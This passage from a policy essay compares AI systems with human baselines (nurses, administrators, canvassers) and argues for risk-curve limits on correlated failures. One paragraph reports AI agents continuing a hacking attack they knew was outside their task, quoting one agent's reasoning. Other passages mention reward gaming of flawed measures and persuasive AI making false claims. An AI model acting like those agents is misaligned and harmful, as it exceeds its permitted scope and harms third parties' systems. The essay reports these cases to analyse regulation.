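Regulators also make these choices in public and can change them. The FDA switched from fixed margins to ratios when survival after heart attacks improved, and Britain has consulted on what counts as a careful driver. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that one advantage of formal specifications over companies' secret instructions is that they are open to democratic input. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that specifications are weak because they are closed and fixed. Revising them regularly would at least reduce that weakness.

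This reply works well for drugs and cars but less well for AI. The European guidelines on non-inferiority that regulators are now replacing date from 2000 and 2005, while an AI system can change several times in a year. A flawed measure also does more damage when a developer trains a system on it. People game official targets too, but training amounts to a systematic search for ways to game them. For example, if a measure counts only missed emergencies, the easiest way for a medical chatbot to score well is to tell everyone to go to hospital.

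### Three tasks

The difficulty of choosing a baseline varies a lot between tasks:

| Element | Medical triage advice | Software agent with access to live systems | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Nurse on an advice line | Administrator with the same access | Canvasser, campaign leaflet or nobody |
| Outcome | Missed emergencies and needless hospital visits | Outages, lost data and break-ins | False claims, or changed minds |
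| Exposure | Enquiries | Changes made to a system | Claims, conversations or people reached |
| Margin | A few more or fewer errors per 10,000 enquiries | Probably stricter than for people | No accepted basis |
| Confidence | Large trial with medical follow-up | Hard to reach for rare disasters | Easy for opinions, hard for elections |
| Domain | Adults in one country with listed symptoms | Named systems and permissions | Almost any topic and audience |

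Triage, the task of deciding how urgently someone needs care, suits a human baseline best. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a medical agent whose specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment. No doctor always meets that specification, and a baseline would supply the error rate it lacks. Suppose nurses miss an emergency in 10 of every 10,000 calls, and the regulator allows a chatbot to miss 12. If the chatbot is as good as the nurses, a trial needs about 525,000 enquiries in each group for a 90% chance of showing that the chatbot is within that margin.

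That would be a huge medical trial, but a popular chatbot could collect enough enquiries quickly. Follow-up is harder, because the developer doesn't normally find out whether a user had a heart attack that night. A health service that can link conversations to hospital records could do the trial and also count needless visits.

The obvious comparator for a software agent is a human administrator with the same access, but the agent may make far more changes. Suppose an administrator makes 20 changes a day and causes one serious outage per 10,000 changes, or about one every two working years. An agent with the same error rate that makes 20,000 changes a day causes two outages a day. If people would eventually have made all those changes, the total number of outages is the same. But the agent leaves its colleagues far less time to notice a mistake before it makes the next one, which is an argument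 for a stricter margin.

Harm to other people's systems is even harder to specify. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a reader asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Each step might be innocent, and the proof would need to cover every system the program could touch. A human standard helps here because employers expect administrators to keep backups, test changes and stay out of systems they have no permission to use, without requiring such a proof. Software can check much of this conduct automatically.

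Some strange failures also fall clearly below the human standard. Großmann cites a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents continued an attack even though they had recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A competent administrator who couldn't finish a job would not break into another company's computers, just as a competent driver would not drag a pedestrian along the road.

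### When human conduct has more than human effects

Political persuasion fits worst. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted by text with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. These are the average shifts towards the persuader's side, compared with people who chatted about something non-political:

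| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

AI also did better than professional fundraisers at raising donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

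Suppose the law required AI to behave like a conscientious canvasser who is polite and argues from facts. An AI system could comply in every message and still move opinion twice as far as real canvassers do. Its advantage seems to come mostly from writing more, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only matched the coached debaters. Rules for human canvassers don't need to limit how fast they write, so a standard based on those rules might not limit AI's speed either.

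A human baseline for accuracy has the same problem with exposure. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the study's figures imply that coached debaters made four or five. If a tenth of the claims were false in both cases (an invented rate), AI would be as accurate as the debaters per claim but make about eight times as many false claims per conversation. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

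A regulator could instead limit effects by forbidding AI to be more persuasive than a human canvasser, but changing someone's mind is not in itself harmful. If accurate information persuades a parent to vaccinate a child, the parent is probably better off. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the value of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. An AI system could therefore swing an election while being more honest than the campaign leaflets it replaces.

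The size of the effect also depends on when researchers measure it. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points could still decide a close vote, but it is much less alarming than the first-day lead of 5.6 points.

### What driving has

Driving has several advantages that many general-purpose AI tasks lack, besides having the mile as a unit of exposure. A crash usually leaves a damaged car, and often a police report and an insurance claim, while bad advice may never come to light. Governments have recorded human crashes for decades. A robotaxi company can also confine its cars to a few cities, whereas a chatbot's users may ask about anything.

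Even with these advantages, the two estimates of San Francisco's human injury crash rate described earlier differ by a factor of five. Triage has most of the same advantages, provided someone follows up with the patients. For software agents, outages can be counted, but no records cover all human administrators the way police crash records cover drivers. For persuasion, there are plenty of conversations to count, but people don't agree on which results are bad.

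### One mistake, a billion users

An average rate also hides how harm is distributed over time, which can differ between many human advisers and one model. Suppose a billion people ask for advice every day, and on average one answer in a million causes serious harm. If a billion human advisers answer them and make their mistakes independently, about 1,000 people are harmed each day. Now suppose one model gives all the advice. It harms nobody on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the other day a faulty update makes it harm one user in 1,000, or a million people.

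| People harmed | Independent human errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary day | About 940 to 1,060 | 0 |
| Worst day in 1,000 | About 1,100 | 1,000,000 |

Hospitals around the world could treat 1,000 extra patients a day without much trouble. They would struggle with a million at once.

Errors don't have to be strongly linked for this to matter. If ρ is the correlation between harm to one user and harm to another (0 if their risks are independent, 1 if they always suffer harm together), the spread in the daily total is:

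```
Variance = n·p·(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

With n = 1 billion users and p = 1 in a million:
ρ = 0                  standard deviation ≈ 32
ρ = 1 in a million     standard deviation ≈ 1,000
ρ = 1 in 1,000         standard deviation ≈ 32,000
```

The last line shows the faulty update. With a billion users, even a correlation of one in a million makes the daily total about 30 times as variable.

Shared errors also undermine the statistics. The model in the example has a 48% chance of getting through two years, or 730 billion answers, without harming anyone. If it did, the rule of three would put its rate of harm below about one in 240 billion, when the true average is one in a million. The rule assumes independent errors, but these errors are shared, so the number of days matters far more than the number of answers.

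A developer can, however, correct a shared error for everyone at once. If the company noticed the faulty update within an hour, about 42,000 people would suffer harm instead of a million, and the long-run average would fall to 42 a day, far below the human advisers' 1,000. This helps only when harm shows up quickly. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since a whole profession can share a bad habit, as the eye doctors in *Helling* arguably did.

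A baseline for a widely used model therefore needs a limit on the size of a single failure as well as an average. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a suitable tool, the societal risk curve, which limits how often accidents of each size may happen. For example, a curve might allow harm to 2,000 people on any day but harm to more than 100,000 only once a century. The model would fail this test and the human advisers would pass it, although their averages are the same.

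The effects of persuasion can add up in a similar way, even without any error. Human canvassers work for opposing campaigns, so their effects partly cancel, whereas one model could lean slightly in the same direction in every conversation, with nothing to offset it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models argue for.

### Separate baselines and absolute limits

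Setting separate human baselines for bounded tasks and absolute limits for catastrophic harm is more promising than using one baseline for everything. A triage service would have to match nurses, and a software agent would have to match administrators. Helping someone make a pandemic virus would be unacceptable regardless of how the system compared with people. Britain's workplace rules have a similar structure, with an upper limit on risk and a more flexible test below it.

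Some absolute limits may be provable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a remote off switch. There is some precedent for narrow proofs holding up in practice. Ammann notes that formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, among them a helicopter that carries people.

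Dickson is sceptical about proving DNA safe, because predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body for years. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. They are probably right about proving a sequence harmless. But proving that a machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list requires no model of the body. That proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

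The difficulty with limits like these is technical, and disagreement about values is a minor problem because almost everyone wants to avoid a pandemic. With persuasion, researchers can measure the effects quite well, but people disagree about which of them are harmful.

Separate baselines are weakest at the boundary between tasks. If users ask a chatbot 50 million medical questions a day and it fails to recognise 2% of them as medical, a million questions a day fall outside the triage baseline. One might be a request for a fasting plan from someone who doesn't mention having diabetes. Developers could also try to avoid the baseline by declaring that their product is not for medical use, so regulators would have to look at what people actually use it for.

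An agent might also perform several tasks in sequence, such as reading a patient's records, advising the patient and then changing a prescription. It could meet a separate baseline for each step when the steps are tested individually. In use, however, a mistake in reading the records carries over into the advice and the prescription, and there may be no pharmacist to catch it. Großmann argues more broadly that systems which are acceptable individually can still produce bad results together. The regulator would need to test the whole sequence against the people who now do it, including the checks they make on each other.

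Everyday political persuasion fits neither half of the scheme, because it has no accepted human baseline and is not usually catastrophic. Regulators would have to write rules for it directly and defend them as political choices. A limit on speed and length would bring AI close to human persuasiveness in each conversation, but it would also give people less information and would not limit the number of conversations. Each canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in their whole career, and a popular chatbot could hold that many at once. Labelling AI messages would be less controversial, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research has not found that labels make the messages less persuasive.
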